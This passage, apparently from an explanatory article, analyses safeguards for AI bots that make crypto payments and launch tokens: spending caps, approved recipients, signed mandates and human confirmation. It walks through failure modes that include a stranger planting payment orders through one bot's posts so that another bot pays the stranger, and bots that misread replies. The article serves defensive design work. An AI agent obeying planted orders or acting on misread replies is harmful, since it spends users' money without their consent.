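The researchers also ran 16 claims on the live Base blockchain, which shows that the system works but not that operators would lock up enough money. Their example payout is 0.1 ether, which was worth about $214 when Bankrbot sent away some $174,000 of DRB. An operator could promise a larger payout but would have to set aside more money. Only the registered user of a session can claim, so people who bought a token at the wrong time would get nothing. The scheme also excludes delegation to agents that don't run the recording software, and nearly all agents on a public feed don't.

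### One chain, four failures

A small example shows how much each measure can do. A person has $2,000 in a wallet that bot B can spend from, and sometimes asks bot A to arrange a $20 payment to an illustrator. A posts the request, B reads it and B pays. The chain can then fail in each of the four ways described at the start:

- In the loop, B announces the payment, A thanks it, and B takes each thank-you as an order to pay the illustrator another $20.
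- In the misread reply, the person only asked what the illustrator charges, and B takes A's answer as an order.
- In the planted order, a stranger gets A to post requests for $45 payments to the stranger's own wallet.
- In the unit error, B misplaces the decimal point and tries to send the illustrator $2,000.

| Measure | Loop | Misread reply | Planted order | Unit error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of $50 per payment | No effect | No effect | No effect | Stops it |
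| Limit of $100 a day | Stops it after five payments | No effect | Stops it after two payments | Stops it |
| Approved recipients only | No effect | Stops it only if the illustrator isn't on the list | Stops it | No effect |
| Fresh confirmation from the person | Stops it at the second payment | Stops it | Stops it if the person checks the recipient | Stops it if the screen shows the final amount |
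| Signed mandate for one $20 payment to the illustrator | Stops it at the second payment | Stops it, as nobody signed one | Stops it | Stops it |
| Delegation record | Helps afterwards | Helps afterwards | Helps afterwards | Helps afterwards |
| Full liability or insurance | May repay the loss | May repay the loss | May repay the loss | May repay the loss |

A firebreak appears twice in the table because it has two options, fresh confirmation and full liability. Insurance pays only if the failure broke a promise the operator made, and it would be hard to write a checkable promise that B will never misread a reply.

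The mandate does best, but only because the person has directly chosen the payment by deciding its amount and recipient. A looser mandate, such as one allowing $50 to any illustrator this week, leaves more to the bots and gives less protection. The mandate also needs software that reliably counts how often it is used and checks whom it pays, and Louck found weaknesses in both.

The first three measures never interrupt the person. Without them, three of the four failures could cost almost all of the $2,000. With all three in place and the illustrator on the approved list, the most the person could lose in a day is $80, from the loop, because the first $20 was a payment the person wanted. If nobody noticed, the loop would resume each day and empty the wallet within about three weeks. The measures have to check the final transaction, not B's arithmetic, and they have to stay in the code, which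 Bankr's block on Grok did not.

Token launches are harder to control because a launch has no recipient and may cost the launcher almost nothing, so lists of approved recipients and spending caps do little. The remaining options are to require confirmation or a signed request, or to limit the number of launches.

### Too many questions, and nobody to set the rules

If a person has to approve every payment, they might as well make the payments themselves. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who get too many approval requests start to approve them without thinking. They also warn against keeping a person in the chain mainly to take the blame, with no real control over the outcome. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) lists as an open question when human oversight reduces risk and when it gives attackers one more thing to exploit.

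Wallets could ask for approval less often, so that people are more likely to read each request. Suppose a person receives 50 payment requests a day, of which one in 1,000 is wrong. They will tap "yes" for about 20 days before a bad one arrives, and by then they have probably stopped reading. If the wallet instead approves small payments to known recipients and asks only about the other 4%, the person sees two requests a day. If all the bad ones are among them, one in 40 is wrong, which is frequent enough to make each request worth checking. But some bad payments are small and go to known recipients, as in the misread reply, and the wallet would now approve those without asking. That may be acceptable when the loss is $20.

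The question must also reach the right person, but Clanker's may reach only another bot. AP2 avoids this by requiring a screen without a language model. Launch bots could copy this part of the protocol without waiting for a standard.

Nobody can impose a common rule on an open network. Tomašev and colleagues note that agents competing on price and speed have a reason to skip safety checks, so they want mandatory minimum checks for tasks such as financial transactions. X could require these checks of bots on its platform, but on Farcaster any program can read a post and act on it, and the bot that asks users the fewest questions may well attract the most users.

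This is a strong objection to schemes that need cooperation, including shared delegation records, RAILS and any mandate that passes between agents. It is much weaker against spending limits, because B's operator can cap payments, restrict recipients and refuse orders from other bots without A's operator's agreement. The wallet provider can do the same, and is often better placed to. For example, a low default cap at Bankr would protect account holders who don't know they have a wallet.
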